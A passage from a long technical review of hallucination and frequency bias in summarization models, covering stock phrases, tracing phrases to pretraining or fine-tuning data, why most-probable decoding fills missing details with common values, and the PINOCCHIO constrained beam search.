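The phrase "insufficient evidence" is often true, because reviewers frequently find only a few small or badly run trials. In the version of the Cochrane data that DeYoung and colleagues used, 31% to 35% of the reviews report a statistically significant effect. A system that always reported no significant effect would therefore be right about two thirds of the time.

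PlanSum, an older system, came close to never reporting a significant effect. DeYoung and colleagues used an automatic classifier to judge whether each summary reported one, and compared the result with the review's statistical analysis. The two agreed for 68.3% of PlanSum's summaries and 68.6% of the human-written conclusions. But PlanSum's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to reviews with and without an effect, was 0.41, about what a system would get by never reporting an effect. The human-written conclusions scored 0.58.

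These figures are rough because the classifier makes many mistakes. For example, it labeled the cautious ibuprofen conclusion as reporting no significant difference. "Insufficient evidence" and "no significant effect" are also different claims, since a significant result from two weak trials may still be insufficient evidence.

A better test is to change the trials and see whether the summary's conclusion changes. DeYoung and colleagues took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed some of the trials so that the pooled result changed from an effect to no effect, or the reverse. Most systems had lower macro-F1 scores than on the original reviews, and the accuracy of GPT-4, the newest model in the study, fell from 64% to 53%. The researchers concluded that the models respond too little to changes in the trials.

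Calling these summaries unfaithful is also difficult because the annotators in the 2023 study compared them with the Cochrane authors' conclusions, not with the trial abstracts that the systems had received. The Cochrane authors read the full reports and judged how well each trial was run, so a summary can follow the abstracts accurately and still disagree with the Cochrane conclusions. The study shows that the systems greatly overused "insufficient evidence", but it did not check whether each use was wrong, so it does not show how many were hallucinations.

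Even people find these conclusions hard to compare. When two doctors rated the same summaries for Wallace and colleagues, they disagreed most often about reviews that reported a lack of reliable evidence but some sign of a benefit. If a summary mentioned only the lack of evidence, it was unclear how much to lower its rating for omitting the possible benefit.

### Newer models make the opposite mistake

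Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested large language models on similar tasks. None counted repeated phrases, so they can't show directly whether models still repeat "insufficient evidence". But they mostly describe other kinds of errors, often overconfident claims.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 284 Cochrane findings. For each finding, the models had to choose whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there were insufficient data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, was right 62% of the time. All the models did poorly when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", and tended to choose a more definite answer. In one case, the reviewers considered a trial of COVID-19 testing in schools inconclusive because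 of missing data and wide margins of error, but DeepSeek V3 answered that there was no difference. A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model overuses a phrase, but a model with a strong default to "insufficient evidence" should have found the uncertain cases easier.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) used a task closer to the original one, in which models wrote the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses from the abstracts of their studies. With the correct abstracts, Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 3.16 out of 5 for agreement with the published conclusions. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, its score fell to 1.01, and the other models' scores fell to about the same level. Ha and colleagues consider this a dangerous weakness because the models accepted false evidence without question. The result is reassuring about frequency bias, however, because a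 summarizer that wrote the same stock conclusion whatever the studies found would have been much less affected by the reversal.

In the most recent test, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web for evidence and write conclusions for 268 new Cochrane reviews, with access to the reviews themselves blocked. They scored each conclusion from 0 to 1 by how well its individual facts matched the review. The best of the original eight systems reached 0.34 and a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.41, while the reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95. The agents may have scored lower partly because they found different studies, but the researchers also found failures in combining the evidence in 18 of the 20 agent logs they examined. These failures included inventing effect sizes and overstating the certainty of evidence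 that was "very uncertain".

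## Tracing a phrase to pretraining or fine-tuning

Many of the long phrases that the medical systems repeated also occur in the Cochrane summaries they learned from, so fine-tuning is a likely source. Other cases are less clear. PEGASUS wrote "click here for all the latest transfer news" although its fine-tuning data never contained the phrase, and a phrase that does appear in the fine-tuning data may have been just as common in pretraining text. Problems in fine-tuning data are easier to fix because a team can search and edit 200,000 reference summaries, while pretraining text contains billions of words and developers often don't publish it.

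Xu and Durrett found a way to investigate whether a phrase comes from pretraining or fine-tuning that doesn't require searching the text used in either. They removed the article from BART's input and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word.

### Predicting the next word without the article

Suppose BART, fine-tuned on XSum, has written part of a summary. Xu and Durrett compare three sets of probabilities for the next word, all based on the same partial summary:

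- those of the full summarizer, which has the article
- those of the same summarizer without the article
- those of BART as it was before fine-tuning, also without the article

If the summarizer makes nearly the same prediction without the article, the words already in the summary were enough to produce it. If BART could not make that prediction before fine-tuning, it probably learned to do so from the XSum summaries.

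To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are, $P$ and $Q$, they use the L1 distance, which adds up the differences over the whole vocabulary:

$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 2 if no word has a nonzero probability in both. Xu and Durrett tried the more common KL divergence but found it very unstable with such a large vocabulary.

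In a made-up example with only two possible words, the full summarizer gives "journalists" a probability of 0.90, the summarizer without an article gives it 0.85, and pretrained BART gives it 0.05. The other word gets the rest. The distance between the two versions of the summarizer is $|0.90-0.85| + |0.10-0.15| = 0.1$. The distance between the full summarizer and pretrained BART is $|0.90-0.05| + |0.10-0.95| = 1.7$. A small first distance combined with a large second one suggests that the word comes from fine-tuning.

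Xu and Durrett plotted the two distances for every word piece that BART generates and divided the plot into four regions. The table shows these regions and the share of word pieces in each for summaries of XSum articles.

| Region | Distance from pretrained BART | Distance from summarizer without article | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 69.6 |
| Language-model-like | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 17.6 |
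| Pretraining | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.1 |

The remaining 8% or so fall between the regions. Xu and Durrett drew the boundaries by eye, but many points lie in the corners or along the edges of the map, so moving the boundaries a little would not change much.

In the context region, neither model can make the prediction without the article. In the language-model-like region, both can, and about half of the word pieces are function words such as prepositions and articles. This region also includes familiar names, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In the fine-tuning region, the largest group is auxiliary verbs (32%), probably because so many BBC openings use "has" or "have" to report what people have done. The pretraining region is the oddest, because fine-tuning seems to have made predictions without the article worse. Its largest group is proper nouns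 (37%).

### Phrases learned from XSum

To check the fine-tuning region, Xu and Durrett counted word pairs in the training summaries. For each pair, the table gives the percentage of the first word's occurrences that are followed by the second. For example, "from" follows "letters" about half the time in XSum summaries.

| Word pair | XSum (%) | CNN/DailyMail (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "letters from" | 49.4 | 2.6 |
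| "African journalists" | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| "of letters" | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "Britain's" | 58.6 | 29.1 |
| "m (£" | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| All pairs in the region | 16.2 | 6.0 |

The top three rows come from the phrase "in our series of letters from African journalists", which opens 0.5% of XSum's summaries. The pair "m (£" appears in sums of money. Across the whole region, the pairs are 2.7 times as common in XSum as in CNN/DailyMail.

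That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because BART learned to imitate XSum, so almost any word pair in its output is likely to be more common in XSum than in a different news dataset. A better comparison would be with word pairs from the other regions of the map, or with counts from pretraining text. The evidence for the "letters" phrase is stronger because the phrase hardly appears in CNN/DailyMail.

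Only one "of" in a thousand comes before "letters", but this pair count ignores the earlier words that BART also uses to predict the next one. In XSum, "in our series of" is probably followed by "letters" most of the time.

The map also can't fully explain why the phrase appears where it does not belong, because it classifies each word given the words before it. Once a summary begins "In our series of", the rest of the formula is easy to predict without the source article, but something must first lead the model to start the formula. In one of Xu and Durrett's examples, BART uses it for a piece about the challenges facing Nigeria's president, with the columnist Farai Sevenzo as the author, and there it is plausible. PEGASUS gave summaries of Reddit posts the same opening, and in those cases it is the first few words that are hard to explain.

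### Names and idioms from pretraining

Xu and Durrett took their examples from CNN/DailyMail because its pretraining region is larger than XSum's. The table shows BART's most probable next word, with its probability, for each of four partial summaries. Where the top prediction was only part of a word, the table gives that part.

| Summary so far | Pretrained, no article | Summarizer, no article | Summarizer with article |
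| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "…was named man of the" | match (0.99) | year (0.99) | match (0.99) |
| "…desperate to emulate Kylie" | Jenner (0.99) | Min (0.99) | Jenner (0.80) |
| "…the withdrawal of Adam" | L (0.96) | F (0.34) | L (0.99) |
| "…the Launch of Ed" | Miliband (0.95) | ible (0.94) | Miliband (0.99) |

"Min" is the start of "Minogue", and "L" is the start of "Lallana", an England footballer. All four words in the last column are correct, and the articles support them. These cases therefore show that pretraining can supply a word, but not that it caused a hallucination.

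Xu and Durrett suspected that BART had already read some of the test articles or their summaries during pretraining, because the pretrained model was so sure of "Jenner" even though there are other famous people called Kylie. They searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for text from CNN and the Daily Mail published between March and May 2015. They counted an example as included if a page shared more than three seven-word sequences with the reference summary. OpenWebText included 512 of the 11,490 test examples (4.46%) and 3.31% of the validation examples. Over 90% of the matches they inspected contained large parts of the reference summary.

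The true overlap is probably higher, because the search covered only two websites and three months, and the researchers could not confirm exactly what each model had read. But the check does not show that the Jenner or Lallana summaries were among the matches. BART could also have learned these names from other news stories, since "Kylie Jenner" was a common phrase in 2015.

XSum has the same problem. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that 15.49% of XSum's test summaries appear in C4, the web text used to pretrain T5, when capitalization and punctuation are ignored. This figure is not directly comparable with the 4.46%, because the matching rules differ and one sentence is easier to match in full than several. The overlap means that a model pretrained on web text may have encountered BBC opening sentences before fine-tuning. The map can show that BART began to predict a phrase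 in a certain position after fine-tuning, but not that the phrase was absent from its pretraining data.

Including summaries in a model's pretraining data does not necessarily help it reproduce them later. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments that added test data from XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a dialogue dataset to the pretraining data. Models whose pretraining data included the summaries but not the articles did worse on the test than the baseline.

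### Predictable words are often correct

A word that BART can predict without the article, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq", is often right, and even a detail that the article does not support may be true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. The articles did not support 30.4% of these details, but annotators looked up the unsupported ones and found that about half (15.5% of the total) were true. One summary correctly called Mr Juncker "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", although the article gave neither the title nor the first name.

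Cao and colleagues also estimated how probable each detail was with and without the article. The false details mostly had low probabilities in both cases. This counts against a simple version of frequency bias, because if BART's false details were usually just the most common ones, they should be easy to predict without the article. The no-article probability also added little to error detection. A classifier that distinguished true from false details had an F1 score of 81.8, which fell to 80.1 without the no-article probability and to 70.3 without the probability given the article.

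This evidence doesn't rule out frequency bias. The probabilities estimated without the article came from pretrained BART, which would not assign a high probability to a detail that is common only in XSum. The study also covered names and numbers, not whole stock phrases. And the most common detail can still have a low probability if there are many alternatives, as with the number of people injured in a road accident.

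Words in the context region of the map are not necessarily safe either. In a summary of the London election story, BART wrote "David Cameron". Without the article, "Cameron" had a probability of only 0.01 after "David". When Xu and Durrett showed BART a single word from the article, "minister", the probability rose to 0.90. "David" and "minister" together were enough for BART to supply the surname from training, without reading it in the article.

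Cameron was prime minister at the time, so the name was correct. But a model could use the same association to name a former prime minister in an article about a new one. The invented arrests in the fire summaries could arise the same way. The map would assign such words to the context region, even though frequency had determined which words appeared.

This may be the more common pattern for names. Xu and Durrett's figures imply that about three quarters of the pieces of proper nouns in BART's XSum summaries are in the context region, and only about 9% in the pretraining and fine-tuning regions combined. Cao and colleagues found that nearly a third of the names and other details in such summaries were unsupported or misstated the article. The two studies counted different things, but unless nearly all the predictable names were wrong, many of the errors must have been in words that depended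 on the article.

### What removing the article can prove

When the summarizer makes the same prediction without the article, the article was not necessary for that prediction, but the full model may still have used it. BART may have copied "Khan" from the London story even though it could have predicted the name without it. Xu and Durrett acknowledge that the full model might be doing something different internally. Changing the surname throughout the article would be one way to test this. If the surname in the summary changed to match, the model was using the article.

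BART was also never trained to summarize without an article, so its behavior without one might be meaningless. To test this, Xu and Durrett fine-tuned another copy of BART to write XSum's reference summaries with no articles at all. When the original summarizer was also run without an article, the two models' top predictions for the next word matched in 55% of cases. Xu and Durrett considered this fairly high, since neither model can predict most of the words that depend on the article. The level of agreement is still a reason for caution about any single word. The summarizer's probability of 0.99 for "Min" after "Kylie" is as suspicious as pretrained BART's 0.99 for "Jenner", and it may be partly a side effect of the missing article.

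The pretraining and fine-tuning regions are also small, together containing 4.6% of word pieces, or about one per average-length XSum summary. Many of those are harmless words such as "has". A rare stock phrase could still matter a great deal to the few readers who see it.

### Searching the training data

Searching a model's training data gives more direct evidence of what it was trained on, but is possible only if the developer has published the data. The Allen Institute for AI has done so for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a response from one of these models and the model's training data. The data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct comprises 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly all from pretraining, with 34 billion from a middle stage and 1.6 billion from the final stage, which includes fine-tuning. The tool can show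 which stages' data contained a phrase. In one example, it traced a line of arithmetic to the final stage.

OLMoTrace is less suited to stock phrases. It finds the longest runs of words in a response that also occur in the training data, then keeps about 23 of them for a response of average length. It multiplies the frequencies of the words in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which favors long runs with unusual words. For example, it would drop "There is insufficient evidence to support the use" in favor of an equally long run containing the name of a drug. The tool also shows at most ten documents per run, so a user can't tell how common a phrase is if it occurs in more than ten.

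Checking whether a phrase could come from pretraining requires counting how often it appears in web text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of such text and provided a public website that counts any exact phrase, usually within seconds. It can show, for example, how common "click here for all the latest transfer news" is. PEGASUS and BART were not pretrained on exactly these collections, though, so a high count would make pretraining a plausible source without confirming it.

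#### Near matches

Exact search works badly for formulas with a changeable part, such as the "letters" opening followed by a columnist's name. Each new name breaks the match into shorter pieces, which occur in many documents. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with code. After the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace still did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first.

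Language models make such substitutions themselves. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the beginnings of passages that occur many times in its training data and compared its continuations with the originals. In one, "shy, redundant" became "timid, recursive" and "irritation" became "annoyance", while the rest of the sentence barely changed. On average, OLMo reproduced 5.3% of the passages word for word and 6.4% with the same sequence of parts of speech. A newer search tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), can find phrases in very large collections even if some words have been replaced, added or left out, so it should suit stock phrases better.

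Failing to find a phrase in the training data does not prove that the model invented it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models, found 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages, because near-copies and shorter fragments remained in the data or because the passage followed an easy pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. So the wording usually came from the training data, but often from text that an exact search would have missed.

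#### Matches and causes

Finding a phrase in the training data does not prove that the model learned it there. The OLMoTrace paper warns against reading its matches as causes, and a common phrase will often turn up in every stage of training. Checking when the model learned the phrase gives better evidence. Shaib and colleagues tested copies of OLMo saved at different points in pretraining. In the first copy, after 4 billion tokens, the model already favored its recurrent sentence patterns over other sequences. That rules out fine-tuning as the origin of those patterns, though fine-tuning could have made the model use them more.

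A stronger test would vary the two stages separately. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) takes this approach to biases in reasoning, using two open models with different pretraining and instruction data. For summaries, one could fine-tune two pretrained models on XSum and, separately, on CNN/DailyMail, then check whether a phrase's appearance depends on the pretrained model or the dataset.

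Experiments with newer models support the idea that models fall back on common text when the prompt gives them little information. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To*, compared the output of three open models, including OLMo 3 32B, with their full training data. The longest run of text that the output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, and 25 to 32 when it was the opening of a training document. In three of the four comparisons, models given no prompt or one common word reproduced about as much training text as they did from those openings, or more. Most of it was text that occurs many times, such as licenses, code and templates. None of these tests involved summaries, and a summarizer normally has a whole article to work from. But the results suggest that removing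 the article, as Xu and Durrett did, may itself push a model towards stock text.

*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether frequent wording is more likely to be wrong. The researchers had two small open models answer questions and counted how often the wording of the questions and answers appeared in 1.3 trillion tokens of pretraining data. When the models answered from memory, very frequent answers were often wrong. But frequency alone was a weak predictor of errors, and the model's confidence was a better one.

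When the models had to take the answer from a passage, which is closer to summarizing, the relationship reversed, and answers more common in the training data were more often right. This may be partly because short answers are more common in any large body of text and easier to match exactly with the expected answer, which is how the researchers decided whether an answer was right.

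## Football transfer reports: filling in details with the most common value

The BBC article *Brian Graham* covers, in five short sentences, the footballer's move from the Scottish club Hibernian to Cheltenham Town, a club in the fourth tier of English football. XSum uses the first sentence, in which Cheltenham "have signed Hibernian striker Brian Graham on a free transfer", as the reference summary and the other four as the source. King and colleagues ran that source through BART, which produced a summary in which Cheltenham signed "Hibernian midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season".

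| Detail | Source | Reference summary | BART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New club | "the Gloucestershire outfit" | Cheltenham Town | Cheltenham Town |
| Division | not given | League Two | League Two |
| First name | not given | Brian | Scott |
| Position | not given | striker | midfielder |
| Terms | two-year contract | free transfer | loan to end of season |

BART got the last three details wrong. The source gives neither the first name nor the position, so BART could only leave them out or fill them in from training. The loan is a different kind of error because it contradicts the source, in which Graham signed for two years. King and colleagues list the three errors together, but their explanation concerns missing details, so it fits the name and position much better than the loan.

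BART also filled in two missing details correctly. The source never names Cheltenham Town or League Two, but BART apparently inferred them from the mentions of Gloucestershire and of a match against Crawley Town. Even "Scott" may not be just the most common value, since the source calls Graham a "Scot".

King and colleagues looked at 43 XSum summaries of player signings. All gave the player's full name, 88% gave the position and 78% gave the length of the deal, often without support from the source. The sample is small, but the pattern is strong enough for a model to learn that summaries of signings include these details.

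### Why a guess beats an omission

King and colleagues turn this into a short formal argument. They call a detail that summaries of a given topic usually mention a field. For a summary $y$, let $F(y)$ be the value of one field, such as "midfielder" for the position, or $\emptyset$ if the summary leaves the field out. The model's probability for a value $f$, given the source $x$, is the total probability of all the summaries that contain it:

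$$P(F = f \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,F(y)=f} p(y \mid x)$$

They assume that the system outputs the single most probable summary, $\hat{y} = \arg\max_y p(y \mid x)$. They also assume monotonicity, meaning that a more probable value always has a more probable best summary. If $P(F=f \mid x) > P(F=f' \mid x)$, then

$$\max_{y:\,F(y)=f} p(y \mid x) \;>\; \max_{y:\,F(y)=f'} p(y \mid x)$$

This seems reasonable because one can usually swap "striker" for "midfielder" and leave the rest of the sentence alone.

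The output therefore contains the most probable value of the field. If it contained some other value $f'$, then by monotonicity a summary with the most probable value would have a higher probability than the output. This is impossible because the output is the most probable summary.

The system treats omission as one more possible value, so it states a position whenever its best guess is more probable than omission, even if that guess is probably wrong. For example, if omission has a probability of 0.12 and seven positions share the rest equally, each position has a probability of 0.126, and the system states one of them. With eight equally likely positions, each has a probability of 0.11, and the system leaves the position out.

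First names are the extreme case. If the training summaries never omit them, the probability of omission is close to zero, so even a very unlikely name is more probable. King and colleagues report that when an XSum source refers to someone only as "Mr" or "Ms" and a surname, any reference summary that mentions that person includes a first name. BART also always supplied a first name, which was frequently wrong. Their experiments suggested that BART would call anyone with the surname Conte "Antonio", after the football coach.

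### From 35% to 100%

Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the position in one transfer report. The 12% for omission comes from the 43 summaries, and the other figures are made up.

| Position in the summary | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Midfielder | 0.35 |
| Striker | 0.25 |
| Defender | 0.20 |
| Goalkeeper | 0.08 |
| None | 0.12 |

Under King and colleagues' assumptions, the system writes "midfielder". It does so for every report with these same probabilities, so a value with a 35% probability appears in 100% of the outputs. This amplification would happen even if the model's probabilities were perfectly accurate, because it comes from always choosing the most probable value.

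Sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability, would avoid the amplification. Over 100 reports, it would produce "midfielder" about 35 times, "striker" about 25 times and no position about 12 times. But the individual summaries would be less accurate. If the journalists' own summaries follow the same probabilities, always writing "midfielder" gives the same position as the journalist in 35 cases out of 100. Sampling does so in only about 23, since $0.35^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.08^2 \approx 0.23$.

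Human ratings of real summaries show the same pattern. For *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people rate BART's summaries of 200 XSum articles. The raters found no factual error in 43.5% of the summaries from beam search and 45.0% of those from greedy search, which takes the most probable word at each step. The figure was only 32.0% for nucleus sampling, which draws from the most probable words that together make up 90% of the probability, so sampling makes errors more frequent as well as more varied.

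The clearest measurements of the amplification come from machine translation. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang et al., 2020) found that a German-to-English system using sampling produced "she" in 35% of the cases where the human translation had it, compared with 4% for a system using beam search. That gap may exaggerate the effect of search, because the researchers stopped training the beam-search system early so that both systems had the same overall quality score. In fully trained models, beam search still shifted pronouns towards whichever gender was more common in the training data. This meant male pronouns in English and "sie" in German, although "sie" can also mean "they" or "you".

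*To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) compares how often translations keep the grammatical pattern of the original sentence. Beam search kept it more often than sampling did, and the difference was largest for patterns that sampling kept 40% to 50% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect from choosing the most probable output, since a rare pattern seldom ranks first and a nearly universal one can't become much more common.

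In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) found that random samples from translation models reproduced the word statistics of the training data fairly well, while the output of beam search deviated from them. None of these three studies involved summaries, but they used similar models and search procedures.

### Where the argument can fail

Monotonicity can fail because a search for the most probable summary compares whole sentences, and some values can be worded in more ways than others. In the example above, suppose ten wordings share the 0.35 probability of "midfielder" equally, at 0.035 each, and one standard sentence has half of the 0.12 for omission, or 0.06. The most probable summary then leaves the position out, although "midfielder" is still the most probable value.

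Synonyms cause a related problem. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) points out that words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability between them. A model might give "striker" a 22% chance, "forward" 18% and "midfielder" 30%. Choosing the most probable word then gives "midfielder", even though the model gives a 40% chance that the player is an attacker.

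A more basic difficulty is that the most probable output is often useless. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched exhaustively for the most probable output of a Chinese-to-English translation model, and for 57.7% of sentences it was an empty string. If summarization models behave the same way, always choosing the most probable summary would often produce an empty one, which states no position at all. King and colleagues leave beam search and length adjustments out of their analysis, so the argument is best read as an account of why some ordinary-looking summaries are more probable than others.

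Beam search can also make omission less likely than the argument implies. A summary that omits the position after "have signed Hibernian" goes straight to a name, so the 12% probability of omission is divided among all the possible first names. If "Scott" gets a tenth of that, the search compares 0.35 for "midfielder" with 0.012 for "Scott". A search that keeps only a few partial summaries could drop every version without a position, even where omission was the most probable choice overall.

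### Scores that reward a guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about newer models and the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. If a test gave partial credit $t$ for declining to answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above $t$. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), notes that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

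They study question answering, and the mechanism they describe differs from King and colleagues'. Models fill in the position in transfer reports because the training summaries rarely omit it, whereas they guess on the tests because leaving out an answer earns no credit. But ROUGE, a score used for summarization, works much like these tests.

The ROUGE-1 score of a summary is $2m/(n+r)$, where $n$ is its length in words, $r$ is the length of the reference and $m$ is the number of matching words. Adding a word that matches with probability $q$ changes the expected score to $2(m+q)/(n+r+1)$, which is an improvement if $q$ is greater than half the current score, $m/(n+r)$. BART's average score on XSum is 0.444, so adding a guessed word to a typical summary raises the expected score if the word's chance of matching is above about 22%, as it is for "midfielder", at 35%.

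BART's summary of the Graham report has three errors, but it shares nine words with the reference and gets a ROUGE score of 0.53. A summary that keeps to the source, such as "Graham has left Hibs for a Gloucestershire club and could face Crawley Town on Saturday", scores 0.33. BART's training does not maximize ROUGE directly, but researchers who choose between models by their ROUGE scores will tend to choose models that fill in details missing from the source.

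### Signs of the effect in BART's output

If BART fills gaps with common values, those values should be even more common in its output than in the training summaries. King and colleagues checked this for players' positions. Midfielder is the most frequent position in the training summaries, followed by striker and defender. BART's summaries of test articles were more concentrated on the common positions.

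BART's summaries were not all about midfielders, though. King and colleagues suggest that BART had learned spurious associations between other words in the source and particular positions. Some of the variety may have a simpler cause, since some sources state the player's position and others give real clues to it, such as a number of goals. The comparison doesn't separate these sources from those with no information about position, which are the only ones where filling in a default position would be a hallucination.

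King and colleagues also looked for the same bias across all phrases. They counted how many different n-grams occur once in a set of summaries, how many occur twice, and so on, and plotted the counts on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly on a downward-sloping line, and a flatter line means that very frequent phrases make up more of the text. For three-word phrases, the slope is −2.55 for the human summaries and −2.06 for BART's. This means that with each tenfold increase in frequency, the number of different phrases falls by a factor of about 355 in the human summaries, but only about 115 in BART's. For two-word phrases, the slopes are closer, at −2.10 and −1.93. The differences are statistically significant, but the counts include every phrase, whether or not the source supports it.

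The argument also requires that reference summaries often contain details the source lacks. King and colleagues checked by hand and found this far more often in XSum than in CNN/DailyMail, and *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021) reports a similar contrast for whole summaries. About 55% of a sample from XSum mentioned people, things or facts missing from the article (two were only incomplete), compared with 18% from CNN/DailyMail. An obvious remedy to try is therefore training on cleaner references.

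#### Patterns that earn a high score

To see how BART benefits from common patterns, King and colleagues took the summaries where BART beat their own system by the most on ROUGE-L. They wrote a search pattern for each summary and counted the matches. The table leaves out one summary that followed no obvious pattern.

| Pattern | Training and validation summaries | BART's test summaries | Fully supported |
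| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police name a person of a given age who died | 47 | 4 | 0 |
| Tony Xia and Aston Villa | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| "All pictures are copyrighted" | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| A team extends its lead at the top with a win | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Forfar Athletic at the top of Scottish League Two | 10 | 1 | 0 |

In four of the five rows, BART reproduced a familiar kind of sentence with at least one wrong detail. The rows were chosen for their high scores, so they don't show how often this happens.

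"All pictures are copyrighted" differs from the other phrases. It is leftover text from BBC pages that XSum includes as a summary, and it makes up only about 0.02% of the training and validation summaries. The phrase is useless as a summary, but King and colleagues judged all four uses in BART's output to be consistent with the source rather than hallucinated.

Yoshida and colleagues did not study XSum, but they offer a possible explanation for how such a rare sentence can become the most probable output. Like "I don't know" in dialogue, the sentence has one fixed wording, while good outputs split their probability among many wordings. In one of their calculations, a model learns perfectly from data in which some examples have been replaced by one of ten fixed bad outputs. If there are 20 equally good outputs, a bad one becomes the most probable only when more than a third of the examples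 are replaced. If there are $2^{100}$ good outputs, replacing one example in a trillion is more than enough.

#### The invented fires

The nine invented fire reports test more directly how BART handles missing details, because King and colleagues wrote them and knew what they left out. The places did not exist, so BART could not have remembered the arrests and hospital cases from stories about those places. King and colleagues conclude that BART was reproducing patterns and word associations instead of applying facts or common sense.

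The sources differed only in the building and the place, but just three of the nine summaries attributed the account to the police or fire service. Neither difference has any bearing on who gave the account, so including and omitting the attribution must have been close in probability, and small changes in the source were enough to change the result. King and colleagues give no counts to support their statement that fire reports often mention arrests and injuries, so the test does not show that BART chose the most common ending.

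### Blocking unsupported words

King and colleagues' remedy is PINOCCHIO, a modified beam search that needs no further training of the model. At each step it takes the most probable continuations and rejects those whose next word fails a test of support. If it rejects them all, it deletes the last word of every partial summary, forbids that path and tries again. After too many of these backtracks, it stops without producing a summary. It also discards finished summaries that needed several backtracks and had high average entropy.

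The test consists of up to eight yes-or-no checks, and a word needs to pass only one of them. They are of three kinds:

- Confidence. One check passes a word if it is among the model's top two predictions and the entropy is low (below 1.0 for XSum). Another looks at whether enough of the top ten predictions match the parts of the source that the model is attending to, meaning the parts that most influence its next prediction.
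- Support in the source. Four checks compare the word with the passages that receive the most attention. For example, a word passes if the single most attended passage contains it, or if at least three of the top five do.
- Common words. One check passes words such as "the" and "of", though King and colleagues switched it off for XSum. The other passes any word among the top five predictions of RoBERTa, a separate language model.

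With the made-up probabilities for Graham's position, the entropy is about 1.49, so "midfielder" would fail the low-entropy check. If the source contained nothing similar and RoBERTa did not predict the word, PINOCCHIO would reject it and try the next candidate. But if the model gave "midfielder" a probability of 0.95, the word would pass whether or not the source supported it. The RoBERTa check is also an odd fit for this problem, because a word that another language model predicts may be the same common value that fills a gap.

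BART was so likely to produce a first name that blocking "Scott" would only lead to another one. PINOCCHIO therefore replaces an unsupported first name with "Mr" or "Ms". King and colleagues recommend a gender-neutral title for real use, since a first name doesn't determine a person's gender.

#### What it gained and what it cost

Human raters scored summaries from 1 to 5 for how well the source supported them. On XSum, the share with a perfect score rose from 28.7% for BART to 42.2% with PINOCCHIO. On a dataset of descriptions of scientific concepts, it rose from 20.9% to 39.6%.

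Much of PINOCCHIO's gain over BART on XSum came from skipping articles. Raters saw 282 summaries by BART but only 211 by PINOCCHIO, which produced none for the other 71 articles. The number of fully supported summaries rose only from about 81 to 89, while the rest fell from about 201 to 122. BART's summaries of the 71 skipped articles scored 0.44 points below its average, so leaving them out would alone have raised its mean score from 3.91 to about 4.06. PINOCCHIO's mean was 4.19, so roughly half of the improvement came from skipping difficult articles and half from writing better summaries of the others.

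PINOCCHIO often refused to produce a summary, which may be the right choice when a source can't support the usual kind. It produced summaries for 8,345 of the 11,333 XSum test articles (74%) and for 40% of the scientific concepts. On CNN/DailyMail, it skipped only 47 of 10,990 articles and left the ROUGE scores unchanged, as one would expect where references contain few unsupported words.

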